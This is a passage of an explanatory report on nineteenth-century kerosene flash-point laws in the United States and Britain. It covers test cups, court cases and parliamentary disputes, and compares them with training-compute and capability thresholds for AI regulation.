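# Nineteenth-Century Kerosene Flash-Point Laws and What They Teach About AI Capability Thresholds

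## Lamp oil, flash points and AI thresholds: the basic ideas

A flash-point law sets a temperature below which lamp oil must not give off flammable vapour. Legislators in the United States and Britain wrote the first such laws in the 1860s, when kerosene, a cheap oil distilled from petroleum, was becoming a common household lamp fuel and lamp fires were killing its users. Chemists, refiners, inspectors and politicians then argued for decades over how high to set the temperature, which instrument to measure it with and who should do the testing.

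Since 2023, legislators and AI companies have written thresholds for artificial intelligence. Some are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Others describe a dangerous ability, such as automated hacking, and call for extra safeguards once a model has it. As with the oil laws, people want to act before the harm happens, so they have to measure something other than the harm. Nobody seems to have compared the two before, so the comparison is this report's own. The conclusion examines how much of it holds.

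### From crude oil to lamp oil

Crude petroleum is a mixture of many hydrocarbons, which are molecules of carbon and hydrogen. The smaller, lighter ones boil at lower temperatures, so a refiner can separate them by heating. Bien's *In the Archives*, a local-history column on kerosene in Michigan, likens the early refineries to whiskey stills. A fire burned under a large metal vat, and a pipe led from the top down through a trough of cold water. The lightest hydrocarbons boiled off first, turned back to liquid in the cold pipe and dripped into a container. Heavier ones followed as the fire grew hotter, and a worker at the end of the pipe judged the change by measuring the liquid's density.

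When refiners distilled crude oil, the first product was naphtha, a group of light, volatile liquids that includes benzine and gasoline. Kerosene came next, leaving a heavy residue that refiners made into lubricating oil and paraffin wax. Groves and Thorp's *Chemical Technology or Chemistry in Its Applications to Arts and Manufactures*, an 1895 handbook with petroleum chapters by the chemist Boverton Redwood, lists typical yields for American crude of about 12 per cent naphtha, 75 per cent ordinary kerosene, 6 per cent residue and a little coke.

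There is no natural boundary between naphtha and kerosene, so the refiner set one by choosing when to switch the stream from the naphtha tank to the kerosene tank. For ordinary oil, he switched at a specific gravity of about 0.729 (water is 1). For a safer, more expensive grade, he waited until 0.753 and mixed what came over in between into his ordinary oil. Switching earlier gave him more kerosene to sell but made it more dangerous.

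Refiners had a financial reason to switch early. In the 1860s gasoline and the other light products had so few uses that they sold for a few pennies a gallon, and Bien writes that many refiners let them run into the kerosene and that some dealers then added more. Too much heavy oil, by contrast, made kerosene burn badly in the lamp. Redwood described the refiner's aim as the largest yield of oil that would burn well and still pass the required test. A legal limit on vapour therefore also helped determine how much of each barrel of crude a refiner could sell as lamp oil.

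### How a lamp explodes

In a kerosene lamp, a cotton wick draws oil from a reservoir up through a metal tube to the flame, which usually has a glass chimney around it. As the oil burns away, air fills the space it leaves in the reservoir. The lamp warms the remaining oil, which gives off vapour that mixes with this air.

That mixture burns only within certain proportions. Shepherd and Perez (2007), in *Kerosene Lamps and Cookstoves*, put the range for gasoline at 1.3 to 7.1 per cent vapour by volume, and the lower limit for kerosene at about 0.7 per cent. A mixture has too little fuel to burn below its range and too little air above it. At room temperature, pure kerosene gives off too little vapour to reach the lower limit, which is why, as Bien notes, a lit match thrown into a cup of it goes out.

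With naphtha, however, one volume of liquid turns into about 141 volumes of vapour, and each volume of vapour can make about 35 volumes of air strongly explosive, by Redwood's figures. A teaspoonful can therefore make some 25 litres of air strongly explosive, far more than the reservoir of a table lamp holds.

The vapour in a lamp explodes only if a flame reaches it. Redwood and Sir Frederick Abel, the chemist behind the closed-cup test that became British law in 1879, described how this happened in a report of 1890. Carrying a lamp roughly could shake vapour out past a loose wick and into the flame. A draught could cool the lamp, drawing in air and the flame with it, and blowing down the chimney could also force the flame inside. The flame could also enter through a badly closed filling hole. Sometimes a charred wick fell into the oil while still burning.

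Bien describes a death that fits this account. In May 1866 Maria Benham, a fifteen-year-old in Ann Arbor, Michigan, took the chimney off her lamp and flipped her apron at the flame to put it out. The lamp exploded, and she died the next morning. Nobody can now say what was in the oil, but Abel and Redwood later described a gust of air across an open burner as one cause of lamp explosions.

Their report also has two findings that suggest less vapour does not always mean more safety. The first is that an oil that gives off vapour very freely may fill the reservoir with more than the air can burn, so any explosion is feeble, while a less volatile oil may come closer to the ideal proportion and explode harder. German experiments, which Redwood also cites, found that the most violent explosions happened at about 14°F above the temperature at which the oil first gave off enough vapour to burn.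 The second is that some of the less volatile oils climbed the wick poorly and burned hotter, which warmed the lamp more. Abel and Redwood added that many supposed explosions were really accidents in which someone had dropped or knocked over a lamp. In the 1890s, people in Britain argued bitterly about how much a vapour test could do to prevent deaths from such accidents.

### Flash point, fire test and the two cups

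The flash point of an oil is the lowest temperature at which its vapour, mixed with air, ignites briefly when a small flame comes near. To find it, a tester slowly warms a sample in a cup, brings the flame to it at intervals and reads the thermometer at the first flash. If he keeps heating the sample, it reaches a higher temperature, called the fire test, at which the oil itself catches and keeps burning. The fire test is higher because the oil must give off vapour fast enough to sustain a flame, rather than just enough for a brief flash.

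The lower an oil's flash point, the more dangerous it is. In a warm kitchen, an oil that flashes at 70°F already gives off flammable vapour, while one that flashes at 150°F is far from doing so.

Very little naphtha is enough to move the number. Shepherd and Perez mixed measured amounts of gasoline into aviation kerosene, which is close to lamp kerosene, and found that each 1 per cent of gasoline lowered the flash point by roughly 7 to 11°F, as long as the total stayed small. One of their kerosenes flashed at 114°F when pure. At the rate they measured for that sample, two parts of gasoline in a hundred would take it just below 100°F. Their model of the effect is short:

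X_K / L_K + X_G / L_G = 1

Here X_K and X_G are the shares of kerosene vapour and gasoline vapour in the air above the liquid, and L_K and L_G are the smallest shares at which each vapour would burn alone. The flash point is the temperature at which X_K/L_K and X_G/L_G add up to one. Each vapour's share depends on how much of that fuel is in the liquid and how readily it evaporates. At room temperature gasoline's vapour pressure is about a hundred times that of kerosene, so a mixture with 1% gasoline gives off roughly as much gasoline vapour as kerosene vapour.

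A buyer could not see any of this. When Shepherd and Perez poured the two fuels together without stirring, the fuels mixed completely and showed no sign of separating ten days later.

The reading also depends on the cup. An open cup lets vapour escape, while a closed cup has a lid that holds it in until the tester opens it to the flame, so the vapour becomes concentrated enough to burn at a lower temperature. Kuchta and Burgess (1970), in *Recommendation of Flash Point Method for Evaluation of Flammability Hazard*, a report for the US Bureau of Mines, found that hexanol, an alcohol, flashes at 145°F in a closed cup and 183°F in a standard open one. In the open cup, lowering the test flame from an inch and a quarter above the liquid to an eighth of an inch reduced the reading for the same alcohol from 200°F to about 150°F.

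Kuchta and Burgess recommended the closed cup for most liquids because its errors fall on the cautious side and because vapour builds up fastest in small enclosed spaces. The air space in a lamp is one such space. They also found that the two cups' flash-point readings differed most for blends containing a little of a more volatile fuel. Kerosene with some naphtha in it is such a blend, so the open cup was probably most misleading for the oil that inspectors were looking for.

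One nineteenth-century oil shows all three readings. American refiners made a grade for the British market that the trade called 120 fire-test oil:

| What the tester observes | Reading for the same oil |
|---|---|
| Vapour flashes in a closed cup (Abel's) | 73°F |
| Vapour flashes in an open cup | about 100°F |
| Oil catches and keeps burning (fire test) | 120°F |

The top and bottom figures come from Groves and Thorp. The middle one follows from the 27-degree difference between open and closed cups that Parliament accepted in 1879. One scale cannot be converted into another by adding or subtracting a fixed number. The next grade down had a fire test of 110°F and flashed at 70°F in Abel's cup, so a ten-degree drop in the fire test matched a drop of only three degrees in Abel's cup. A householder who bought "110-degree oil" could have flammable vapour in the lamp on any warm evening.

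According to Fire Engineering's *dangerous duality of kerosene*, some dealers exploited the confusion by holding a lighted match over an open vessel of naphtha to "prove" that even naphtha was not explosive. But a little of the same liquid, shaken in a can, exploded as soon as someone put a light in.

### The parts of a legal threshold

People usually refer to a flash-point law by its minimum temperature, but that number determines very little until the law also specifies which instrument and procedure to use, what sample to test, who tests it and what happens if the oil fails.

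The choice of instrument can change the result of a flash-point test. In 1891, Michigan's legislature replaced the closed cup with an open one, which, as Bien explains, made oil appear safer than it was. Refiners could then sell a lower grade of oil without changing how they refined it.

The procedure specifies details such as how fast to heat the oil and where to hold the flame. Even with modern written instructions, according to Kuchta and Burgess, different laboratories' results for the same liquid may differ by up to 4°F with one common closed cup in the range that matters for kerosene, and by up to 30°F with the least reliable open cup. Most of the differences that nineteenth-century legislators argued over were smaller than 30°F.

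The result of a flash-point test depends partly on when the oil is sampled and tested. The lightest parts of an oil evaporate first, so the flash point gradually rises while a sample stands open or is poured between vessels. An oil that correctly passes at the refinery can also become dangerous before it reaches the shop if a dealer adds naphtha.

Someone also has to do the testing. Under Michigan's first law, of 1869, a county got an inspector only if five citizens petitioned the governor. The inspector had to bring his own equipment, and the law did not specify what kind.

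In 1902 the British Home Secretary, Aretas Akers-Douglas, told Parliament that New York State law required a flash point of 100°F in a closed cup (Hansard, 1902). According to evidence from 1896, however, the state had no system for enforcing this, though New York City did enforce the same test. Akers-Douglas was correcting his statement of nine days earlier that New York used an open fire test, which was true of Pennsylvania. The minister responsible for Britain's own petroleum law had confused two of the readings in the table above. An oil that just passed at 100°F in a closed cup would have been far safer than one that just passed an open fire test at the same temperature.

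### What the AI thresholds measure

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step during training as it processes data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as a multiplication. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, runs at 312 trillion operations a second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. One A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. Developers reach that total by running thousands of chips at once.

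A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using it. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage if they are misused or fail. Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so before the model can do any harm, and an outsider such as the company renting out the chips can check it.

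They also call compute an imperfect proxy. Some large models may be harmless, some small ones may be dangerous, and better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same ability. So they want to use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

The closer look means testing what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems and a count of how many the model solves. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. A benchmark score may be part of the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, but someone has to judge what the score implies about that level of ability.

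A flash test examines the finished oil and detects vapour that will burn, which is itself a step towards the accident. Training compute measures what went into making a model, as if an inspector had judged kerosene by how long the refiner heated it. On this reasoning, a test of a model's abilities is more like a flash test than a measure of compute is. But testing abilities is slower and harder, and it requires a model to test, which is why Heim and Koessler would have regulators measure compute first.

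## The United States, 1859 to the 1880s: choosing a number and a test

Edwin Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in 1859, and within eight years Congress had made it a crime to sell lamp oil that caught fire too easily. The Supreme Court soon left the matter to the states. State legislators agreed that naphtha made the oil dangerous, but they chose different temperature limits and different testing instruments. By the end of the century, a dealer could legally sell a barrel of oil in one state and face a fine for selling it in another, and a buyer could not tell from the temperatures in the two laws which was stricter.

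### Why refiners left the naphtha in

Naphtha sold for several times as much mixed into kerosene as it did on its own. In January 1870, refined oil in barrels cost about 31 cents a gallon in New York, while the light products, as Bien notes, sold for a few pennies. At those prices, a refiner who left four gallons of naphtha in a forty-gallon barrel made roughly an extra dollar on a barrel worth about $12.50.

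Four gallons would have made a very dangerous oil, but far less could do harm. Two parts in a hundred could spoil a sound kerosene. That was less than a gallon a barrel, worth a little over twenty cents to the refiner. The gain was small for such a large change in the oil, but it added up over thousands of barrels.

A careful refiner had less kerosene to sell than a careless rival, so competition put honest refiners at a disadvantage. In 1882, the New Jersey State Board of Health explained a new state law to local health boards in its *Circular as to Petroleum, Kerosene, &c*. The board complained that poor oil had created "an unfair competition" and reported that many manufacturers had promised to co-operate with the law. The manufacturers had a plausible commercial reason to do so, since a legal minimum would also bind their cheaper competitors.

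Chemists began testing the kerosene that shops sold. Charles F. Chandler, a Columbia chemist who worked for New York's health board, examined the city's kerosene in about 1870 and 1871 and reported that most of it was unsafe. Robert Kedzie, a chemistry professor at Michigan's agricultural college, then tested samples from around the state for its Board of Health, formed in 1873. According to Bien, sellers advertised a flash point of 150°F for most of these oils. Almost all of them flashed lower, and one from Dowagiac flashed at 90°F.

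Some of that shortfall may have come from confusion rather than fraud. The trade usually graded oil by its fire test, and a dealer could have mistaken that higher figure for the flash point, but this mistake would hardly explain a gap of sixty degrees.

Other sellers used no kerosene at all. Kedzie found people selling benzine and naphtha for household lamps under many names, including "Aurora Oil", "Safety Gas" and "Sunlight Non-Explosive Burning Fluid". Others sold secret recipes for making gasoline or benzine safe at home, using ingredients such as chopped potatoes, salt, alum and cream of tartar. None of these ingredients affects how readily the liquid evaporates. Kedzie proposed labeling such products "HOMICIDE MADE EASY; OR, EVERY MAN HIS OWN EXECUTIONER!" M. Wagner & Co. of Marshall, Michigan, charged two dollars for its recipe and claimed that nearly 350,000 families used the result.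 Kedzie noticed that the firm advertised mainly in other states and that people in Marshall had trouble buying anything from it.

### The estimate of 6,000 deaths a year

Writers of the period often estimated that kerosene killed 5,000 to 6,000 Americans a year. The *Baltimore Underwriter*, an insurance paper that Bien quotes, reported in November 1876 that more than 6,000 people had died in the previous year. Six years later the New Jersey State Board of Health cited "a careful estimate" of as many as 6,000 deaths in a single year, without saying who made it or how. The United States did not yet register deaths nationally, so nobody could have simply counted them. The two statements may well be the same number, repeated from one source to another.

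Local counts suggest a much smaller national total than 6,000 deaths. Bien's figures for Michigan in 1891 add up to 93 lamp explosions and 8 stove explosions, with 11 deaths. Michigan then had about one-thirtieth of the country's people, so the same rate nationwide would have meant about 330 deaths that year. A national total of 6,000 would imply about 200 deaths in Michigan alone.

The comparison is rough because Michigan had been inspecting oil for two decades by 1891, and a count of explosions leaves out people who died after pouring kerosene on a fire to get it going, a common accident. The toll was probably higher in the 1870s. Still, these factors are unlikely to explain an eighteenfold gap, and the figure of 6,000 is best read as a measure of how alarmed people were.

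Still, there was good reason for alarm. In New York City, the fire marshal blamed kerosene and other petroleum fuels for 14 of the 64 fires he recorded in August 1870, when short evenings reduced the need for lamps.

### Congress chooses 110 degrees and loses

Congress put its rule into a tax law. Section 29 of the Internal Revenue Act of March 2, 1867, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dewitt*, banned mixing naphtha with lamp oil for sale, or knowingly selling the mixture. It also banned selling petroleum lamp oil "inflammable at less temperature or fire-test than 110 degrees Fahrenheit". The penalties were a fine and imprisonment.

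The word "knowingly" appears only in the ban on selling mixtures. As the section reads, a grocer who did not know his oil contained naphtha was safe from that charge but could still be guilty if the oil caught fire at 105°F. A prosecutor could therefore make a case more easily by testing the oil than by showing what someone had poured into the barrel. Congress did not specify which instrument to use for the test.

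Federal prosecutors charged a seller named Dewitt with offering such oil in Detroit. The two circuit court judges disagreed about whether the section was constitutional and referred the question to the Supreme Court, which answered it in its December 1869 term.

The government's lawyer argued that Michigan seemed to have had no oil law at the time of the sale, so the federal rule displaced nothing. He also argued that oil could move between states, and Congress had power over interstate commerce. He added that the rule might protect railways and the revenue officers who had to gauge and store the barrels, and might help with collecting taxes on other oils.

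Chief Justice Salmon Chase rejected all this. Congress had put no tax on the oil it banned, so the ban could raise revenue only by pushing customers towards other oils, an effect Chase called "too remote and too uncertain". Congress had also repealed the special taxes on lamp oils in 1868 but kept the ban, which suggested to him that the ban was a safety measure with no real connection to taxation. The Constitution left such measures, which lawyers called police regulations, to the states. Section 29 could apply only where no state had authority, as in the District of Columbia.

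The decision was about who could make the rule. Chase did not object to the 110°F threshold or the fire test. But his decision left each state legislature to write its own law, and oil crossed state lines easily. Michigan's 1869 act, for example, did not require inspectors to retest kerosene from outside the state. Bien writes that at about that time Ohio, where the fast-growing Standard Oil had its refineries, changed its law to let refiners inspect their own product.

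### State laws and a patented oil

Maryland kept the federal number, 110°F, and also specified a testing instrument. Its acts of 1870 to 1874, collected in the Maryland State Archives' *The Maryland Code, Public General Laws, 1888*, required lamp oil to stand a fire test at that temperature in "Tagliabue's coal oil tester" or another built on the same principle. Anyone selling oil by the barrel had to stamp the barrel's head with the maker's name and place of business and a warranty that the oil met the test.

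This made the maker responsible for ensuring that the oil met the temperature standard. A manufacturer or wholesaler whose oil failed the test faced a fine of up to $1,000 or up to two years in prison. A shopkeeper selling smaller amounts forfeited the oil and paid a fine of at least $5.

Kentucky's legislators chose a higher threshold in 1874 and had state inspectors test the oil. An inspector branded a cask "standard oil" if its contents did not ignite or keep burning below 130°F, and "unsafe for illuminating purposes" if they did. The "standard oil" brand meant that the oil met the legal standard, not that the Standard Oil Company had refined it. Selling a cask branded unsafe was an offence.

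According to the Court of Appeals of Kentucky, the inspector tested nineteen barrels of Aurora oil belonging to Patterson, a dealer in Paducah, and condemned them. She sold condemned oil anyway. Kedzie had listed the Aurora name among disguised naphthas and benzines, and Patterson admitted that no mixture described in the oil's patent could pass the Kentucky test. She argued that she owned the patent, which the United States had granted in 1867, and that a state could not forbid what the federal government had licensed.

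In *Patterson v. Kentucky*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Patterson's $250 fine in the October 1878 term. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a patent lets an inventor stop other people from making and selling the invention but gives the inventor no new right to sell it. Before the patent, anyone could sell Aurora oil unless a local law forbade it, and local law could still forbid its sale afterwards. Harlan quoted a Delaware court's observation that a man might as well claim a right to commit murder with a weapon because he had patented it.

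Harlan reasoned from the Dewitt case that if the federal oil rule was a police regulation, which Congress had no power to make, then Kentucky's rule was also a police regulation, which the state could make. He declined to consider whether 130°F was a wise choice because he regarded that as the state's business. The inventor of Aurora oil was a Henry C. Dewitt, but neither opinion connects him with the Dewitt prosecuted in Detroit.

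Taken together, the two decisions gave state legislators a free hand over oil sold within their borders.

### Why a temperature?

Legislators could have regulated the oil's ingredients, its density or the lamp, but most chose a temperature threshold. The statutes don't include their reasons, but the practical ones are fairly clear.

A ban on ingredients would have needed a legal definition of naphtha, which has no natural boundary with kerosene. One state's legislators ruled that lamp oil that ignited below 110°F was to be "deemed to be mixed with naphtha", regardless of how it had been made. New Jersey's act of 1882 required sellers to label benzine, gasoline and naphtha correctly, but it used temperature limits to restrict what could go into a household lamp.

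Refiners themselves measured density, which needed only a float in a jar. But density is a poor guide to flash point, because a mixture's density is an average of its parts, while its flash point depends mostly on the lightest part. Adding 2 per cent of naphtha with a specific gravity of 0.70 to kerosene at 0.80 lowers the specific gravity to 0.798, about the same change as warming the oil by five degrees, but it lowers the flash point by fifteen degrees or more. A refiner could hide even that small change in density by adding some heavy oil.

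Density also depended on where the crude came from. It was a fair guide to quality while nearly all American oil came from the eastern fields, but not after drillers opened new fields whose crude had a different composition. We can infer a similar limit for training compute. Developers can also measure compute easily during production, but it is a good guide to the finished model only while everyone builds models in much the same way.

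A few legislators used density as well as temperature. A section of the Oklahoma Constitution, *Kerosene oil*, kept the territory's flash test of 115°F and added a density requirement of 40 degrees on the Baumé scale, a specific gravity of about 0.82. The density requirement was probably meant to keep out heavy oil that burned badly, since the flash test already excluded oil that was too light.

Manufacturers promised safer lamps. In December 1869 a newspaper in Ypsilanti, Michigan, carried an advertisement for a "Non-Explosive Lamp" that offered "Absolute Safety". But families already owned millions of lamps, too many to inspect, while officials could sample oil in barrels at refineries and warehouses. The New Jersey board also thought that the oil was the real cause. Even when people misused kerosene to light fires, it argued, the explosion came from vapour in the can or from the oil's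 "intense inflammability". That argument is reasonable, but it does not cover accidents in which someone knocked over a lamp.

### Tagliabue, Saybolt and Elliott

Once a law set a temperature, the dispute shifted to the instrument used to measure it. Early laws usually specified the Tagliabue tester, named after a family of New York instrument makers. It was a small glass cup of oil standing in a metal cup of water, with a spirit flame underneath and a thermometer in the oil. Maryland's code named the device but left the test procedure to the operator.

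The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to amend Chapter 411, Volume 14, Laws of Delaware*, approved in March 1907, raised the state's fire test to 115°F and added a testing method. The tester starts with water at about 60°F and fills the glass with oil to within a quarter of an inch of the top, wiping the rim and checking that there are no bubbles. At 100°F he removes the flame and lets the oil warm to 103°F. He then holds a small bead of fire, such as one on the end of a string, at least a quarter of an inch above the surface. If the oil does not catch, he tries again at 110°F and 114°F. Oil that still does not burn steadily at 114°F counts as 115-degree oil.

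Saybolt's Electric Tester used a spark instead of a small flame. In August 1879 the New York Produce Exchange, where merchants traded oil, adopted instructions for the tester that the trade had written to settle its own contracts. New Jersey's health board adopted them in 1882, with small changes, as a public safety test.

The operator heats the water bath to 100°F, removes the lamp and puts in a glass of oil that is between 55 and 70°F. When the oil reaches 90°F, he puts the lamp back under the bath and leaves it there. A metal bar sits above the oil, with wires running to a battery and coil. He taps a key once, as briefly as a telegraph dot, and a spark jumps over the oil. He repeats this at every degree, and the temperature at which he sees the first flash is the flash point.

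After the first flash, the tester applies the spark only at set temperatures. For oil of the 110-degree class, these are 95, 100, 104, 108, 110, 113 and 115°F. The fire test is the next listed temperature after the last flash that did not set the oil alight. An oil that flashes at 113°F without catching fire therefore has a fire test of at least 115°F, even though it was not tested at 114°F. Each flash burns off some of the vapour, which is presumably why the instructions fix the number of tries as well as the temperatures.

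New Jersey's act required a flash point of 100°F "or" a fire test of 115°F. Read literally, the act let an oil qualify by passing either test. The health board, which had to enforce the act, called it "the extreme limit of leniency". Oil that failed could still be used in street lamps if the seller marked it "not for inside light".

Elliott's tester, which New York law prescribed, was a closed cup like Abel's.

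Heating speed affected the reading in all of these devices. If the bath heats quickly, the oil near the wall of the cup gets hotter than the oil around the thermometer, so it can flash while the thermometer still reads low. If the bath heats very slowly, the lightest vapour can escape from an open cup, and the reading comes out high. Delaware's legislators allowed a rise of no more than two degrees a minute but set no minimum, so a tester who wanted a high reading could heat the oil as slowly as he liked.

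### North Dakota writes the whole test into law

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Inspection of Illuminating Oils*, approved in March 1897, left much less to the operator. Nearly all of it describes how to measure the flash point, and the last sentence sets the flash point at 120°F.

The cup is a cylinder two and a quarter inches wide and four inches deep. The inspector fills it to within a quarter of an inch of the brim, which takes almost exactly half a pint of oil. The cup stands in a water bath with an inch of clear space below it and three-eighths of an inch around it. The top of the thermometer bulb is a quarter of an inch under the surface of the oil. The inspector starts with the oil and water at ordinary temperature and heats them with an alcohol lamp at two to four degrees a minute, keeping as close to two as he can.

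At 98°F he removes the lamp and waits for the heat left in the water to bring the oil to 100°F. He lights a thin wooden taper and touches the flame to the surface of the oil. If nothing happens, he withdraws the taper at once, puts the lamp back until the oil reaches 103°F, removes the lamp and tests again at 105°F. He repeats this in five-degree steps, heating the oil with the lamp for the first three degrees and without it for the last two, until the oil flashes. The pause lets the heat even out between the water, the oil and the thermometer.

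Because five-degree steps are coarse, the act also has the inspector try the taper every two degrees, without removing the lamp or stirring the oil. If the oil flashes on one of these tries, he removes the lamp, stirs the oil and immediately applies the flame again.

The specification covers even the taper, which must have a tip no more than a sixteenth of an inch thick and carry none of the sulphur found on many matches of the time. The inspector has to use it before a coal forms on the end, and only the flame should touch the oil. If the wood dips in for a second or less and the oil flashes, the test still stands, but he must repeat it without letting the wood touch the oil.

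The legislators had evidently heard of inspectors and dealers arguing over such details, and each clause rules out an excuse. The position of the flame probably mattered most, given how much it changed Kuchta and Burgess's open-cup readings. North Dakota's test touched a lit taper to the oil, while Delaware's held a bead of flame at least a quarter of an inch above it. A 120°F requirement would therefore have been easier for a dealer to meet under Delaware's method.

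Writing the test method into a statute made it harder to improve, because only the legislature could then change it. The North Dakota act allows a little flexibility by letting the State Oil Inspector approve commercial testers that substantially match the description and hold at least half a pint.

### Numbers that could not be compared

Set side by side, the American limits look like a scale running from lax to strict.

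| Law | Minimum | What the tester measured |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1867 | 110°F | Fire test, no instrument named |
| Maryland, 1870s | 110°F | Fire test, Tagliabue's tester |
| Kentucky, 1874 | 130°F | Fire test by a state inspector |
| New Jersey, 1882 | 100°F or 115°F | Flash or fire test, Saybolt's tester |
| North Dakota, 1897 | 120°F | Flash test, open cup, flame touching the oil |
| New York, in force in 1902 | 100°F | Flash test, Elliott's closed cup |
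| Delaware, 1907 | 115°F | Fire test, Tagliabue's tester |

New York's limit was almost certainly stricter in practice than Kentucky's, even though Kentucky has the highest number and New York shares the lowest. The export oil with a 120°F fire test flashed at only 73°F in Abel's cup, and raising its fire test by ten degrees would still have left its flash point well below 100°F.

Legislators also disagreed on how far apart the flash point and the fire test were. New Jersey's two figures differ by 15 degrees. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Legal test for oil*, still in the state's statutes, accepts either a flash test of 110°F or a fire test of 140°F in the same Tagliabue open cup. With Connecticut's 30-degree gap, an oil that just passed a 110-degree fire test would flash at about 80°F even in an open cup.

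Pennsylvania had that same fire test. The statute, as FindLaw prints it, requires 110°F in Tagliabue's open cup, and the test procedure begins with filling the bath with water cooler than 80°F.

The British government had difficulty converting these American limits to its own test. On 9 December 1902 Jasper Tully, an Irish member of Parliament, asked what flash points Pennsylvania and New York required. Akers-Douglas, the Home Secretary, replied that both states used an open-cup fire test and that their limits were equivalent to about 63°F and 73°F in Abel's cup (Hansard, 1902). Britain's limit was 73°F, so on those figures neither state was stricter. This supported Akers-Douglas's position, since he had just told Tully that he saw no stronger case for changing the law.

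Tully, who had sat on the select committee that investigated the subject, objected that the answer contradicted its expert witnesses, but he got no reply. In the correction nine days later, Akers-Douglas said that New York's 100°F in Elliott's cup was equal to "rather less than 100" in Abel's, according to Hansard. That was more than twenty degrees higher than his department's earlier estimate for the same law.

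He let the Pennsylvania figure stand, but it was also doubtful. Groves and Thorp's handbook gives 70°F in Abel's cup for oil with a 110-degree fire test, seven degrees above the Home Office's conversion. Both may have been honest measurements, since two oils that catch fire at the same temperature can contain different amounts of naphtha and so flash at different temperatures.

New York State had one of the strictest limits in the country, but as far as Akers-Douglas knew, it still had no means of enforcing its law outside New York City in 1902.

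### Testing oil on the kitchen stove

Newspapers and magazines taught buyers to test oil themselves. Between 1868 and 1870, dozens of daily papers reprinted a short treatise on the chemistry of a pint of kerosene. Readers were to warm some oil in water and reject it if a lit match ignited its vapour below 110°F.

Fire Engineering published a more detailed version. The reader stands a thermometer in a tin pail of water on the stove and floats a tablespoonful of kerosene on top in a small one-cent baking pan. As the water slowly warms through 70, 75 and 80°F, the reader holds a lighted match to the oil. A flash below 100°F means the oil is "utterly unfit for use".

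People without a thermometer could warm a spoonful of kerosene until it felt moderately hot, or pour half an inch into a saucer and bring a match close. Good kerosene burned only where the match touched it, while a blue flame ran across the whole surface of bad kerosene.

These tests could catch the worst products, such as naphtha sold under a fancy name, but were much less useful for oil with a little naphtha in it. A saucer is in effect a very shallow open cup. An oil that flashed at 90°F, like Kedzie's sample from Dowagiac, would pass the saucer test in a cool kitchen and then give off flammable vapour in a warm lamp. The test was also risky, because people had to heat a suspect liquid on a stove and put a match to it.

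The same article undercut its recommendation of oil that stood 110°F. It reported an unnamed chemist's finding that once a lamp had burned for about twenty minutes, its oil could produce explosive gas at 35 degrees below the oil's igniting point. It also mentioned a claim that only a test of at least 300 degrees would guarantee safety. That is far above the range of ordinary kerosene, and oil that heavy would have had trouble rising up a wick.

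Delaware's act of 1907 let anyone in the state have oil tested by sending a pint to the State Chemist in a clean, sealed container, with one dollar. The chemist kept the dollar if the oil passed. If the oil failed, the buyer got the dollar back, the dealer owed five dollars, and the chemist reported the case to the attorney general for prosecution.

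## Britain, 1862 to 1879: three laws, two instruments and a 27-degree difference

Britain had a single national petroleum law, so its dispute centred on one flash-point threshold. Parliament set the threshold at 100°F in 1862, kept it in 1868 and 1871, and replaced it with 73°F in 1879. Officials maintained that the 1879 change affected only how testers measured the oil. Critics replied that Parliament had made an old error permanent.

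Much of the evidence comes from people who were still arguing about these Acts decades later. In March 1899 the Commons debated a bill to restore 100°F, and Hansard's *House Of Commons* records long speeches from both sides about how the law had reached 73°F. Truth's anonymous *The great oil octopus* (1911) gives the critics' side. It was written to attack Standard Oil and gets some details wrong, such as dating Lord Kelvin's 1896 evidence to 1906, but it also reprints extracts from official documents.

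### 1862: a number without an instrument

The Petroleum Act of 1862 covered petroleum that gave off flammable vapour below 100°F. It required a licence to keep more than 40 gallons of it within 50 yards of a house or a building used to store goods. The Act did not ban the oil or specify how to measure that temperature.

The number matched the advice of Henry Letheby, chemical analyst to the City of London. He considered petroleum "perfectly safe for all practical purposes" if it gave off no flammable vapour below 100°F, because he had never found an ordinary store or lamp that got so hot. His reasoning relied on the temperature of the oil in use, which doesn't depend on the cup a chemist tests it in.

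In 1899 MPs disagreed about which test Parliament had intended in the 1862 Act. When Harold Reckitt, who moved the bill to restore 100°F, described the Act, another member called out that there had been the open test. Reckitt answered that the Act contained no test at all. Alexander Ure, a lawyer who sat for the shale-oil county of Linlithgow, argued that chemists already had accurate methods in 1862 and that Parliament must have meant them to use the best one, though he did not name it.

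By Frederick Abel's later conversion, an oil that flashed at 80°F in a closed cup would flash at about 107°F in the open cup that Parliament adopted in 1868. A dealer with a large stock of this oil needed a licence by the closed-cup reading but not by the open-cup reading.

In 1867 a parliamentary committee on fire protection heard that the Act was having no effect. It recommended a limit of 110°F.

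### One week in June 1868

Sir James Fergusson, the junior minister at the Home Office, introduced a new petroleum bill on 23 April 1868, according to Hansard. Ure said the bill originally set a limit of 110°F. The Petroleum Association, which represented London's importers of mainly American oil, asked for 100°F instead.

The Home Office put the question to three chemists, Letheby, John Attfield and Abel, who reported on 4 June. They would accept 100°F, but only if testers rigidly followed the instructions and used a cup that the chemists had designed. The cup was three inches deep. The tester half-filled it with oil and passed a flame close to the surface.

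By 8 June the Home Office had put the chemists' cup into the bill, but by 15 June it had replaced that cup with a different one, also three inches deep, which the tester filled to the brim. The tester moved the flame along a wire that ran a quarter of an inch above the oil.

Reckitt told the Commons that this mattered because petroleum vapour is heavier than air. In a full cup, the vapour slips over the rim and sinks away, so the oil has to get hotter before enough vapour reaches a flame a quarter of an inch up. In a half-filled cup, an inch and a half of wall holds the vapour in, and the tester lowers the flame to it.

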